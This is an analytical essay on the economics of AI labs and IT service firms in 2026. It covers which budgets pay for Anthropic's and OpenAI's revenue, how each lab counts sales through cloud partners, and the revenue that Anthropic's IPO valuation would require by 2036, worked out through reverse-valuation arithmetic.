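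On 1 October Accenture reported its faster growth and its shares jumped 15.8% to $212.30, according to Insider Monkey's *Accenture (ACN) Soars 15.8% as Q4 Earnings, AI Bookings Crush Disruption Fears*. By the same arithmetic, investors now expected profits to grow by about 2% a year. But the shares had already climbed to about $183 during the rally in software, so nearly two thirds of the rise from the summer average came before the results. Even after the jump, the shares were about 15% lower than a year earlier. The recovery also did not extend to every firm, as Cognizant's shares fell 6% on the day it cut its forecast.

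### What clients still pay service firms to do

Some clients have clearly replaced outside labour with AI. One example is the freelance spending that Stevens tracked. Another is a project at Odyssey Logistics, a freight company, where a seven-person Cognizant team converted old code using Devin, an AI software engineer made by the start-up Cognition. Gandharv reports that Odyssey saved 37% compared with the usual approach, after costs, and service firms did not receive that money. But Odyssey still hired Cognizant, and part of what it spent went to the AI seller.

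AI also creates installation work, because large companies get little use from a model until someone connects it to their records and changes how their employees work. In September 2025, Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, said that "value realization has been underwhelming for many" companies using AI, and that this was why they came to Accenture (Fortune (2025)). More than 400 clients began their first advanced AI work with the firm in its latest fiscal year. At least half of such projects lead to a second one to organize the client's data. TCS puts its AI revenue at $3.1 billion a year.

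Some of this demand is temporary, because a company needs to clean up its data and connect its systems only once, although maintaining them brings in further fees. Business Standard's *Accenture bets on AI, targets mid-single-digit growth for next two years* (2026) describes AI revenue as still too small and irregular to replace the large cost-cutting contracts that drove the industry's growth for decades.

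AI could also bring service firms work that clients now do themselves. Bath & Body Works, an American retailer, is handing Accenture several scattered business functions to run as one service, with AI doing some of the manual work. If AI makes an outside firm much cheaper than a client's own department, the client may outsource enough extra work to raise the firm's revenue even as its price for each task falls. Consistent with this, Accenture's revenue from managed services grew 6% in the last fiscal year, while its consulting revenue grew 3%, both at constant exchange rates. Bek's argument that AI will take outsourced work first implies that consulting would grow faster. However, long contracts may have delayed the loss of outsourcing revenue, and a client that signs one now has probably negotiated a low price.

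Sweet told investors in October that AI efficiencies could affect Accenture's business "more than ever before", but that new demand would far exceed the demand AI replaced. Most of that benefit is some years away under her own targets, which are for mid-single-digit growth until August 2028 and faster growth only after that.

### The labs as suppliers and rivals

Service firms have become an important sales channel for the labs. Accenture calls itself the leading partner of the top three frontier labs. Its bookings from a group of eight AI and data partners, which includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Gemini, more than tripled in a year. Anthropic has chosen Accenture, though not exclusively, for its knowledge of AI, security and safety. Accenture is investing $1 billion over five years in an AI safety business. Sunil cites partnerships with AI labs as one reason software and service shares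 recovered.

Cognizant is working with Anthropic at Travelport, a travel technology company, and belongs to an OpenAI programme in which partners use OpenAI's models to find and fix security flaws. Cognizant also has more than 18,000 employees in a group devoted to Google's Gemini. In arrangements like these, the client pays the service firm to install the model and pays the lab for using it. The lab reaches large companies without first having to build long relationships with them. Accenture, for example, has worked with 195 of its top 200 clients for more than ten years.

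But the service firm also helps choose which model the client uses. Accenture now offers to install and run open models, and Infosys works with both open and closed ones. A firm with a fixed-price contract has a strong reason to choose the cheapest adequate model, because it keeps the savings. In the maintenance example, halving the AI bill would add $10,000 to the firm's profit and take the same amount from the lab.

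A lab that wanted more than the model fee would have to sell the finished service. Labs have taken steps toward this, such as the industry sales teams that Tunguz described, but to compete with consulting firms at scale they would need many more people or far more capable AI. Accenture takes in about $93,000 a year per employee. At that rate, a lab would need about 107,000 employees to bring in $10 billion a year, and more than 21,000 even if AI made each of them five times as productive. At Accenture's operating margin, that revenue would yield about $1.6 billion in operating profit. The lab would also be competing with the consulting firms that help sell its models, and Accenture could respond by recommending another lab's model.

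### A larger prize, with more in the way

ION Analytics wrote in February that Anthropic might prefer investors to think of services because that market is much larger than the one for AI software. Anthropic was then aiming for revenue of $55 billion in 2027. That would be almost 9% of the $636 billion that Gartner expected the world to spend that year on AI software, where Anthropic competes with Microsoft and Google, but only 0.7% of an estimated $7.4 trillion market for professional services.

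The second percentage understates how much revenue service firms would have to lose, because it assumes that Anthropic collects a dollar for each dollar they lose. Sierra charges 25 cents for each dollar that a human agent would cost. At that rate, $55 billion of AI revenue would require service firms to lose $220 billion, or 3% of their market. At the rate of three cents on the dollar in the freelance data, they would have to lose about a quarter of their market.

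Some services should lose revenue to AI sooner than others. Cognizant plans to use agents first where inputs are structured, volume is high and results can be checked quickly, such as in insurance operations and mortgages. In its healthcare software, agents handle routine claims and send difficult ones to people. Call centres meet most of these conditions, and operators that charge for staff time could lose a lot of revenue. An operator that cut its price from $20 a request to match Sierra's $5 would keep the customer but lose three quarters of its revenue on that request.

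Other work is safer from AI because mistakes are expensive and clients can sue the firm that makes them. Suppose a law firm charges $1,000 to review a contract and misses a harmful clause once in 100 reviews, while an AI model costs $10 and misses one twice in 100. If a missed clause costs the client $50,000, the expected total is $1,500 with the law firm and $1,010 with the model, so the model is the better choice. If a missed clause costs $500,000, the totals are $6,000 and $10,010, and the law firm is the better choice. The client can also sue the law firm for negligence, and the firm carries insurance for such claims, which strengthens the case for using it. If a better model matched the law firm's accuracy, the client's right to compensation would be the firm's only remaining advantage.

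Trust is harder for a better model to overcome. ION Analytics says that leading law firms, the big four accounting firms and the largest investment banks lend credibility to the shares and bonds their clients sell. An investor who has never met a company's managers relies partly on the auditor's name, and would still want that name on the accounts even if an AI system had checked every entry. The auditor can then use AI for the checking and keep the client and most of the fee, at least until an equally trusted rival offers a lower price.

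## Whose budgets pay the AI labs today?

Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than seven times its revenue for all of 2025. Over the same period, large software vendors kept growing and the big service firms lost little revenue, so most of Anthropic's new revenue probably came from elsewhere. The largest source appears to be technology companies that pay for AI to write code. Some of them may be hiring fewer engineers as a result, but the labs publish no figures showing this.

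### Growth by quarter

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). The table starts in mid-2025 and uses figures from Sacra and from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Dollars added |
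|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $1.4 billion | | |
| December 2025 | $2.0 billion | 48% | $0.7 billion |
| March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% | $2.7 billion |
| June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | $6.8 billion |
| September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | $5.4 billion |

Cape Fear Advisors (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic, First Read* that the September quarter was the first in which Anthropic added less revenue than in the quarter before. Price cuts explain a little of the slowdown. Nolan reports that cheaper new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, growth would have been 52%, still far below 144%.

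*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found breaking its usage policies. Over nine months, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* (Armstrong, 2026) reports that most of these customers were AI labs "distilling" Claude, which means training their own models on its answers, and that Anthropic cut them off in August and September. These labs paid from their research budgets, so their payments took no revenue from software vendors or consulting firms.

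Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slowdown more on the products. Users disliked several of the year's Opus models, Anthropic's rules on keeping customer data caused problems for its Fable model, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. If he is right about the products, part of the slowdown came from customers moving work between labs. Sacra likewise describes companies that buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work whenever a new release changes which model is better. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the September quarter, which shows that customers switch models quickly.

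### Customers who pay nine times as much

Anthropic said its net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were paying about nine times as much. According to Armstrong, the median for listed software companies is 110%, and the previous record was 189%, set by the data company Snowflake in 2019. In June, the private-company research firm PitchBook (2026) had estimated Anthropic's retention at 140% to 170%.

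Anthropic's definition excludes Pro and Max subscribers, because a fixed-price subscription can't show a customer spending more or less, and it includes only "qualified customers". The 900% figure is also an average, so it would be the same if half the original spending had disappeared and the other half had grown eighteenfold. And a customer that was only trying Claude out last year can multiply its bill by nine without spending very much.

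Even so, the figure shows that a large part of the growth came from existing customers. Total revenue in the September quarter was 12.3 times what it was a year earlier. If every customer who was already paying in 2025 had raised their spending to 900% of its level a year earlier, those customers would have supplied almost three quarters of that revenue. The true share is probably lower, since individual subscribers have less room to spend more.

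Few companies could have cancelled multi-year software contracts fast enough to fund such increases. They could have cut freelancers or delayed hiring more quickly, or accepted lower profits for a while.

### Mostly programming, mostly large customers

Usage brought in $26.3 billion of the nine-month revenue and subscriptions $6.9 billion. The subscription figure combines individual plans with seats that companies buy (GeekPark, 2026, *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*), so individuals supply at most about a fifth of revenue. They matter more as a sales channel, because many programmers start by paying for Claude themselves and then persuade their employers to buy it.

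The accounts don't divide revenue by product, so outsiders have to estimate how much comes from programming. Many cite a comparison from the prospectus. Employees with business accounts who don't use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, while the top 5% of those who do use it cost about $1,500. (GeekPark gives only a ratio of about 20, so the $1,500 may simply be 20 times $75, and the true figure a little lower.)

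That comparison alone doesn't show that programming brings in most of the money. Suppose a company has 1,000 Claude users, 200 of whom write code. The top 5% of the coders are ten people, who together cost $15,000 a month, while the 800 who don't write code could cost up to $60,000. Whether programming accounts for most of the spending depends on the other 190 coders, whom the comparison leaves out.

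Benedict Evans estimates that technology companies pay Anthropic $3 billion to $4 billion a month. Anthropic's revenue averaged $5.7 billion a month in the September quarter, so by his estimate technology companies supply between about half and 70% of it. Not all of that money pays for programming, but these companies use AI mainly for programming.

Anthropic is trying to sell more to other office workers. Rijo reports that adoption of Anthropic's Cowork agent has been higher than Claude Code's was at the same age. But at current spending levels, even very large contracts of this kind add little to Anthropic's revenue. The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. If Deloitte paid $75 a month for each of them, Anthropic would receive about $420 million a year, or half a percent of its run rate.

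Customers that paid at least $100,000 each supplied 74% of revenue in the 12 months to September, or $26.1 billion. There were more than 11,900 of them, up from about 950 a year earlier, and they paid an average of $2.2 million. About 250 paid more than $10 million. Around 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, at an average of roughly $230 each.

Anthropic's five largest customers brought in about 25% of its revenue over the nine months to September but only 21% in the September quarter. If they were the same five companies throughout, their share was close to 29% in the first half, so Anthropic now depends on them less.

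Some large customers build Claude into their own products, which makes it harder to identify who ultimately pays. Spellbook, for example, buys model access to run the contract-review software it sells to lawyers. A law firm's subscription comes out of its software budget, and part of that money reaches an AI lab. According to a Forbes report that Sacra cites, Spellbook moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling a competing product, Claude for Legal. A lab that competes with its customers can gain revenue from end users such as law firms but lose revenue from the software companies that serve them.

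### Sales through partners, and OpenAI's $50 billion

Nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The share rose from about 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to GeekPark. A company that buys Claude this way can use a supplier it has already approved, and the purchase may show up in its accounts as cloud computing even if it uses Claude to answer customer complaints.

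The labs count sales through cloud partners differently. Under US accounting rules, a company that controls the service before the customer receives it books the full price as revenue and treats the partner's cut as an expense. If the company instead supplies a partner that sells the service as its own, it books only what the partner passes on. Anthropic books its cloud sales in full and records partners' fees under sales and marketing, while OpenAI has usually counted only its own share. Both methods can be correct because the labs' contracts with their partners differ, but Futurum Group warns in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* that Anthropic's method makes its headline revenue look larger.

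The effect depends on how much the partners keep. If they kept 20 cents of each dollar of sales made through them, Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 would drop from $16.3 billion to $14.7 billion under OpenAI's method. That method better measures what the lab receives, while Anthropic's is better for measuring what customers spend on AI.

OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. That figure comes from audited accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI was taking in about $50 billion a year. The Wall Street Journal reported that this was roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI describes itself as growing rapidly.

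In September, news outlets had widely reported a figure of $70 billion for OpenAI. Axios explained in October that this figure counted partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does. The $20 billion difference between that figure and the $50 billion one therefore comes from accounting, not a fall in revenue. When partners' sales are counted in full for both companies, OpenAI is about $10 billion behind Anthropic's $80 billion run rate, rather than the $30 billion that the lower figure suggests.

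Two flat months are too few to show that demand for AI has peaked, especially as Anthropic's run rate rose by almost 25% between July and October. If some customers moved from OpenAI to Anthropic during the autumn, some of Anthropic's gain was revenue that OpenAI lost.

OpenAI also depends more on consumers. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and many of the paying ones are individuals. Someone who pays $20 a month for help with cooking and homework has no payroll or outsourcing contract to cut. If half of OpenAI's revenue came from consumers, at most about $25 billion a year could come from the business budgets that the absorption thesis is about.

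### Which budgets the money leaves

Suppose a company with 100 engineers, each earning $200,000 a year, spends $1.5 million a year on Claude Code. It could pay for this by leaving seven or eight engineering jobs unfilled, canceling a contract with an outsourcing firm, dropping some subscriptions, or accepting lower profit in return for more software. Anthropic would record $1.5 million in revenue in each case. No lab reports what its product replaced, and most would have no way of knowing.

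The totals rule out some possibilities. If Anthropic, like Sierra, collected 25 cents for every dollar of labour it replaced, its $80 billion run rate would mean $320 billion a year of lost spending elsewhere. If all of that came from software and IT services, those industries would be losing about 10% of their revenue to Anthropic alone. At the three cents per dollar in the freelance data, they would be losing about 80%.

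The companies' results show nothing close to that. Salesforce grew by about 9% excluding Informatica, so if it had suffered a 10% loss, it would otherwise have grown by 21%, more than twice as fast as in 2024. Infosys's older business is shrinking by about 5% a year, but clients seem to be getting most of that money through lower prices. So either Anthropic collects far more than 25 cents for each dollar it replaces, or most of its revenue comes from other budgets.

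The money could come from wages without anyone noticing. A loss of $320 billion would be about half a percent of wages worldwide, too little to stand out from ordinary changes in hiring. It would be easier to see among programmers. Job postings for software engineers rose early in 2026, which is evidence against large losses there, although the rise doesn't show how many more people companies would have hired without AI.

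The evidence is strongest for research and development budgets, which technology companies use to pay their engineers. Salesforce's $300 million bill for Anthropic's models, for example, is almost entirely for coding by its own engineers. If other technology companies use Claude in the same way, software companies are among the labs' biggest sources of income. The software companies' shareholders bear the cost unless the engineers produce more or the companies employ fewer of them.

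A good deal of the spending is probably new, because customers have responded to lower prices by using much more AI. Anthropic told investors that Opus 5.5 had cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. After a cut of that size, customers have to run about 67% more tasks to keep revenue level. Armstrong notes that Anthropic's quarterly growth rose from 48% to 132% after it cut prices with Opus 4.5 in November 2025. If customers had only been replacing a fixed amount of work, their bills would have fallen. But the newer model was also better, so some of the extra tasks may have replaced work that the old one couldn't do.

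Payment records are more direct evidence, but they are incomplete. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* cites Ramp data showing that in April, for the first time, more businesses paid Anthropic than OpenAI. Ramp's comparison counts businesses rather than spending, so a shop with one $20 seat counts as much as a bank that spends $10 million. The data also covers only payments by Ramp's own customers, and a company that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud appears to be paying Amazon. Nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through cloud platforms, so the data could miss much of that revenue.

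Payment records can show one supplier's income falling as another's rises, as they did in Stevens's study of freelance marketplaces. To learn more broadly which budgets the labs' revenue comes from, researchers would need to track the same companies' spending on software, contractors, wages and AI over several years, and compare it with spending at similar companies that adopted AI later. Even that would miss jobs that companies chose not to advertise.

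### Small savings and large bills

In a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, 40% of those that had invested in AI reported cost savings below 10%. Bain summarised the result as "the value didn't arrive". If AI had replaced much of these companies' software or labour, they should have saved more, so the survey fits the view that much AI spending comes on top of existing budgets.

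But a saving below 10% can still be worth having. A company that spends $100 million a year on customer service and saves 5% would be $2 million better off after paying $3 million for AI. The result is also consistent with up to 60% of the companies having saved 10% or more. Managers who answer such surveys can only estimate what their costs would have been without AI. Bain also sells advice to companies that are disappointed with their results.

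Some customers have started to worry about their AI bills. OpenAI's Sam Altman called concern about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far", and Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have already cut back. Matt Rogers, who runs Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential". A customer that switches to a free model it runs itself still uses AI for the same work, but no longer pays the lab.

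Axios also repeats a consultant's story about a client that accidentally spent $500 million on Claude in one month. The story is hard to believe without more detail, because Anthropic's five largest customers together paid an average of about $920 million a month over the first nine months of 2026, and this client alone would have spent more than half that. The client may have been one of those five, or Anthropic may have waived part of the bill.

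These complaints came around the time of Anthropic's confidential filing, a few days after its May funding round. Its revenue then grew by 47% in one quarter, so other customers' growth must have far outweighed any cutbacks. The surveys of AI budget overruns from earlier in the year are consistent with both the complaints and the growth, since companies go over budget when their use grows faster than they planned.

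Customers could still cut back quickly. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) notes that much of Anthropic's revenue comes without a long-term commitment, even though Anthropic has committed to years of payments for computing. At the end of September, it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to record, equal to about eleven weeks of sales at the latest pace, compared with about 17 months' worth at Salesforce. Anthropic's contracted revenue had grown only 28% since June, more slowly than its sales. A company that replaces its outsourcing firm or a large software system with Claude would normally want a long contract to secure the price and the supply. Most of Anthropic's customers have not signed one, which suggests that they still consider Claude dispensable or expect a cheaper model soon.

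## How much future revenue do the labs' valuations require?

At its listing price of $83 a share, Anthropic needs about $620 billion of annual revenue by 2036 for its shareholders to earn 10% a year. That is about nine times its annualized revenue of $68 billion in the September quarter. Other reasonable assumptions put the required revenue between $360 billion and $1.4 trillion. Analysts who read the same accounts disagree widely about Anthropic's value, mostly because they assume different profit margins and long-term growth.

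### The valuations so far

| Date in 2026 | Lab | Valuation | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | OpenAI | $852 billion | Funding round that raised $122 billion |
| May | Anthropic | $965 billion | Funding round that raised $65 billion |
| August | Anthropic | $2 trillion or more | Reported target for the listing |
| Late October | OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | Target for a new round, cut from $1.4 trillion |
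| 10 November | Anthropic | $1.02 trillion or $1.4 trillion | Top of the price range, $78 a share |
| 18 November | Anthropic | $1.1 trillion or $1.5 trillion | Listing price, $83 a share |
| 3 December | Anthropic | $1.6 trillion or $2.2 trillion | Closing price, $121.04 a share |

OpenAI's March figure comes from AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026), and Anthropic's May figure comes from FutureSearch's *Anthropic IPO Valuation Forecast After the $30B Run Rate Announcement* (2026). The $2 trillion target fell during the autumn. According to Cape Fear Advisors, investors at an October meeting discussed about $1.5 trillion, and some were disappointed that growth had slowed.

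Anthropic then asked for $70 to $78 a share, found more demand than it expected, and settled on $83. It sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, a record for a stock market listing, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). The final total was 1.127 billion shares for $93.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. All seven make chips or rent out computing, so they gain from Anthropic's spending as well as its profits.

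Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and ended that day at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The Chinese news site Sina reports that they had fallen to $73.85 by 25 November, then closed at a record $121.04 on 3 December.

OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation is a target, and no deal has yet closed at that price. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) describes a round of up to $30 billion. A week later, OpenAI was seeking no more than $20 billion and had secured about $11 billion, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). Reports disagree on whether the $1.25 trillion includes the new money, but that changes the figure by about 2% at most.

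### Two valuations from one share price

On 10 November some headlines valued Anthropic at about $1 trillion and others at $1.4 trillion, though all used the same price range. Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, traces the difference to the number of shares counted. Anthropic expected to have about 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the listing. At $70 to $78 each, those shares would be worth $916 billion to $1.02 trillion.

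Anthropic has also promised many shares that it has not yet issued. Employees hold options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price, and restricted stock units, which turn into shares if they stay long enough, and other securities can also convert into shares. Including all of these, the fully diluted valuation was about $1.3 trillion at the middle of the range and $1.4 trillion at the top, which implies roughly 18 billion shares.

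Mixing the two share counts can make a valuation appear to fall more than it did. *Anthropic targets valuation around $1T in blockbuster AI IPO, below initial expectation* (Sorace, 2026) compares the $1.02 trillion figure with the $1.5 trillion that investors had discussed earlier, which looks like a fall of about a third. If the earlier figure was fully diluted, as valuations in private funding rounds usually are, the top of the IPO range was only 7% below it on the same basis.

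The fully diluted share count is better for a ten-year calculation because almost all of the promised shares should exist by 2036 and will have a claim on the profits. It slightly overstates the dilution, because option holders must pay to exercise their options and some employees will leave before their shares vest.

### Working back from the price

A reverse valuation starts with the price and asks what the company must earn to justify it. Suppose an investor buys at $1.5 trillion, wants 10% a year and receives no dividends. After ten years the company must be worth 1.5 × 1.10¹⁰, or about $3.9 trillion. If investors in 2036 pay 25 times yearly profit, profit must be $156 billion. If the company keeps 25 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, revenue must be $623 billion. In one line:

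**revenue needed = price × (1 + return)^years / (profit multiple × profit margin)**

Each dollar of today's valuation therefore requires about 41 cents of yearly revenue in 2036. To reach that level from $68 billion, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 25% a year for ten years.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Revenue needed |
|---|---|
| None | $623 billion |
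| Investors want 8% a year | $518 billion |
| Investors want 12% a year | $745 billion |
| Shares sell for 30 times profit in 2036 | $519 billion |
| Shares sell for 15 times profit in 2036 | $1,038 billion |
| Profit margin of 35% | $445 billion |
| Profit margin of 15% | $1,038 billion |
| 2% more shares every year | $759 billion |
| Fifteen years instead of ten | $1,003 billion, in 2041 |

The row on new shares matters because Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares and may sell more to finance computing. If the number of shares grows 2% a year, it will be 22% higher by 2036, and the company must then be worth $4.7 trillion for each share to have returned 10% a year. New shares hurt existing shareholders less when the company sells them for cash at a fair price, because it can invest the cash.

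A multiple of 25 is generous because it assumes that Anthropic will still have years of fast growth ahead of it in 2036. By the price formula, a company that pays all its profit to shareholders is worth 25 times that profit when the required return exceeds the growth rate by four percentage points. With a required return of 10%, profit would have to grow 6% a year forever after 2036, which is faster than the world economy is likely to grow. With permanent growth of 4%, the multiple falls to 16.7 and the revenue needed rises to $934 billion.

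Errors in the inputs can also compound. With a required return of 12%, a multiple of 20, a 20% margin and 2% more shares a year, the company needs $1.42 trillion of revenue. With a required return of 8%, a multiple of 30, a 30% margin and no new shares, it needs $360 billion. The first figure is about four times the second, though none of the inputs is extreme.

Anthropic's cash probably lowers the revenue its valuation requires only slightly, because the company has compute commitments of about $901 billion and so is likely to have very little cash to spare. It had more than $110 billion before the listing and then raised $119.5 billion. If $200 billion of that were spare, an investor would be paying $1.3 trillion for the business itself, and that price would require $540 billion of revenue.

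By the same calculation, Anthropic would need about $900 billion of revenue in 2036 to justify its share price on 3 December, up from about $550 billion at the low on 25 November. Investors probably didn't learn enough in those six trading days to expect another $350 billion a year. Fewer than a tenth of the outstanding shares had gone to the public in the listing, so modest buying could move the price a long way, and funds that track an index of the largest companies were adding the shares at about that time. The share price is therefore a noisy measure of what investors expect, at least until more of the shares can trade.

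OpenAI would need $354 billion of revenue in 2036 to justify a valuation of $852 billion, and $519 billion to justify $1.25 trillion. To reach $519 billion from its present revenue of about $50 billion, it would have to grow about 26% a year, slightly faster than Anthropic needs to at $83 a share. This comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which excludes its partners' cut from revenue and so should keep more of each dollar it reports. Starting from the $70 billion that includes partners' sales, the required growth is 22% a year.

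In June PitchBook compared the two labs by dividing each one's valuation by a quality score out of ten. Investors were paying $118 billion per point for Anthropic and $178 billion per point for OpenAI, and PitchBook concluded that one of the prices had to be wrong. That doesn't follow, because a company with twice the score won't necessarily earn twice the profit.

### How much of the price is growth?

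Almost all of Anthropic's price is growth premium, the value beyond what its present profits would justify. On the official accounts, the growth premium is more than the whole price, because the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the September quarter.

Sacra also puts Anthropic's adjusted operating margin at 15%, excluding stock-based pay and some large charitable contributions. On $68 billion of revenue, that is about $10 billion a year in profit before tax. If that profit never grew, investors who want a 10% annual return would pay about $100 billion for it. Even with those costs excluded, about 93% of the $1.5 trillion valuation is growth premium. Accenture's growth premium, by contrast, was negative in the summer.

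Cape Fear Advisors estimated a much lower share, 62% to 69% at $1.5 trillion and 71% to 77% at $2 trillion. It valued Anthropic's present revenue at the multiples investors paid for Alphabet and Meta in late October (8.4 and 6.7 times revenue) and attributed the rest of the valuation to growth. This assumes that a dollar of Anthropic's revenue is already worth as much as a dollar of Meta's. But Meta keeps far more of each dollar as profit, and its own share price includes some expected growth. The method therefore estimates how much more Anthropic has to sell, assuming it becomes as profitable as those companies.

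By the same measure, growth made up almost none of Amazon's price when it listed in 1997, at most 19% of Google's in 2004, and 56% to 65% of Facebook's in 2012. For SpaceX this June it was more than 90%. Anthropic's buyers have paid in advance for a much larger share of future growth than early buyers of Amazon and Google did. But most of the companies in this comparison later passed $1 trillion, and it leaves out companies that listed at high prices and failed.

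### Damodaran's $1.48 trillion

A forward valuation instead starts with a forecast of the business and derives a price from it. Two days after Anthropic filed its prospectus, Damodaran published one that valued the company at $1.48 trillion, very close to the eventual listing price. The Chinese financial site JRJ reported his main assumptions.

He forecasts that Anthropic's revenue will be close to $1 trillion in 2036, which requires growth of about 31% a year. His best case is $1.5 trillion and his worst is $200 billion. He assumes an operating margin of 27.5%. If Anthropic paid a quarter of its operating profit in tax, it would earn about $206 billion in 2036.

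Damodaran assumes that every dollar Anthropic invests adds three dollars of yearly revenue, so adding about $930 billion of revenue would take $310 billion of investment over the decade. This ratio is the hardest of his inputs to check. In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026), he points out that the accounts show little investment in computing so far because the spending is committed for future years. If each dollar invested added only one dollar of revenue, Anthropic would have to invest $620 billion more than he assumes, and shareholders would pay for it through lower cash flow or new shares.

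His discount rate is 9.74%, the average return he thinks lenders and shareholders will require. Among the risks he lists are that companies might cut their spending on AI agents in a recession, and that the compute commitments expose Anthropic to default, with a credit rating of BB+, one step below investment grade. He also objects that the founders control 50.1% of the votes, which matters because any such calculation assumes that the profits will eventually reach ordinary shareholders.

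Damodaran's model requires far more revenue than the reverse valuation to support almost the same price, because it lets growth fade after 2036 and so puts a lower value on each dollar of that year's profit. At 9.74% a year, $1.48 trillion grows to about $3.75 trillion by 2036, which is roughly 18 times the profit he forecasts for that year. At a multiple of 25, revenue of about $730 billion would be enough.

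The range of revenue is more informative than the single price. If value moved in proportion to revenue, Anthropic would be worth about $300 billion in his worst case and about $2.2 trillion in his best. The range would be wider in practice, because a lab with $200 billion of revenue would probably have thinner margins. By this rough measure, investors who bought on 3 December paid a price that assumed his best case. He suggested that the prospectus is weak evidence of how the company will eventually turn out.

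### Why $2 trillion could need $400 billion or $3.6 trillion of revenue

While $2 trillion was still the reported target for Anthropic's valuation, several people calculated how much revenue it would require. In his August slides for *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, Damodaran assumed a 30% after-tax margin and a 10% discount rate. He found that Anthropic would need close to $1.2 trillion of revenue if the AI market matured in ten years, and close to $2 trillion if it took fifteen. The later date requires more revenue because an investor who wants 10% a year needs the investment to be worth 61% more after another five years.

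He made the same calculation for the whole AI industry. He put the combined price of its companies at $5 trillion, which he thought was probably too low, and assumed a 20% margin. On those assumptions, the industry would need $5 trillion of yearly revenue after ten years, or more than $8 trillion after fifteen.

*'Most ridiculous IPO of 2026'* (Dina, 2026) reports a calculation by New Constructs, a firm that sells stock research, that Anthropic would need $3.6 trillion of revenue in 2035 to justify a $2 trillion valuation. In October, the firm called the listing "an unprecedented test of investor gullibility". Chan Ahn, cited by Webull, put the required revenue at only $725 billion by 2036, or $950 billion if investors wanted a return of 13% a year instead of 10%. *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (Phalippou, 2026) uses a simpler method. At 25 times profit, a $1.4 trillion valuation requires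 $56 billion of profit, or $280 billion of revenue at a 20% margin. The table applies this method to a $2 trillion valuation.

| Calculation for $2 trillion | Revenue needed | Margin | Profit | Multiple of that profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalippou's method | $400 billion | 20% | $80 billion | 25 |
| Ahn | $725 billion | 25% | $181 billion | 25 |
| Reverse valuation as above | $830 billion | 25% | $207 billion | 25 |
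| Damodaran | $1.2 trillion | 30% | $360 billion | about 14 |
| New Constructs | $3.6 trillion | 10% | $358 billion | about 13 |

The last two multiples are not stated assumptions. They follow from the other numbers if investors require 10% a year.

Damodaran and New Constructs differ by a factor of three on how much revenue Anthropic needs, but they require almost the same profit. The revenue estimates differ entirely because New Constructs assumes a 10% profit margin for the whole decade, while Damodaran assumes 30%. Their disagreement is therefore about pricing power and computing costs, and a reader who has settled on a margin can ignore New Constructs' $3.6 trillion revenue figure.

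Damodaran's valuation and the reverse valuation differ because they use different multiples. The price formula gives a multiple of 14 for profit that grows 3% a year forever. Damodaran assumes the market will mature in 2036, while Ahn expects investors to still be paying a growth company's price then.

Phalippou's $280 billion is a fair estimate of the revenue Anthropic would need in 2036 to hold its valuation at $1.4 trillion, but it leaves out the investor's return. At his 20% margin, that revenue would produce $56 billion of profit. If the shares then sold for 25 times profit, the company would be worth $1.4 trillion, and an investor who had bought at that valuation would have earned nothing in ten years. For that investor to earn 10% a year at the same margin and multiple, Anthropic would need $726 billion of revenue.

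Ahn uses the same inputs as the reverse valuation, but his answer is about an eighth lower. This is possibly because he also counts the cash Anthropic generates before 2036, which reduces what the company must be worth at the end.

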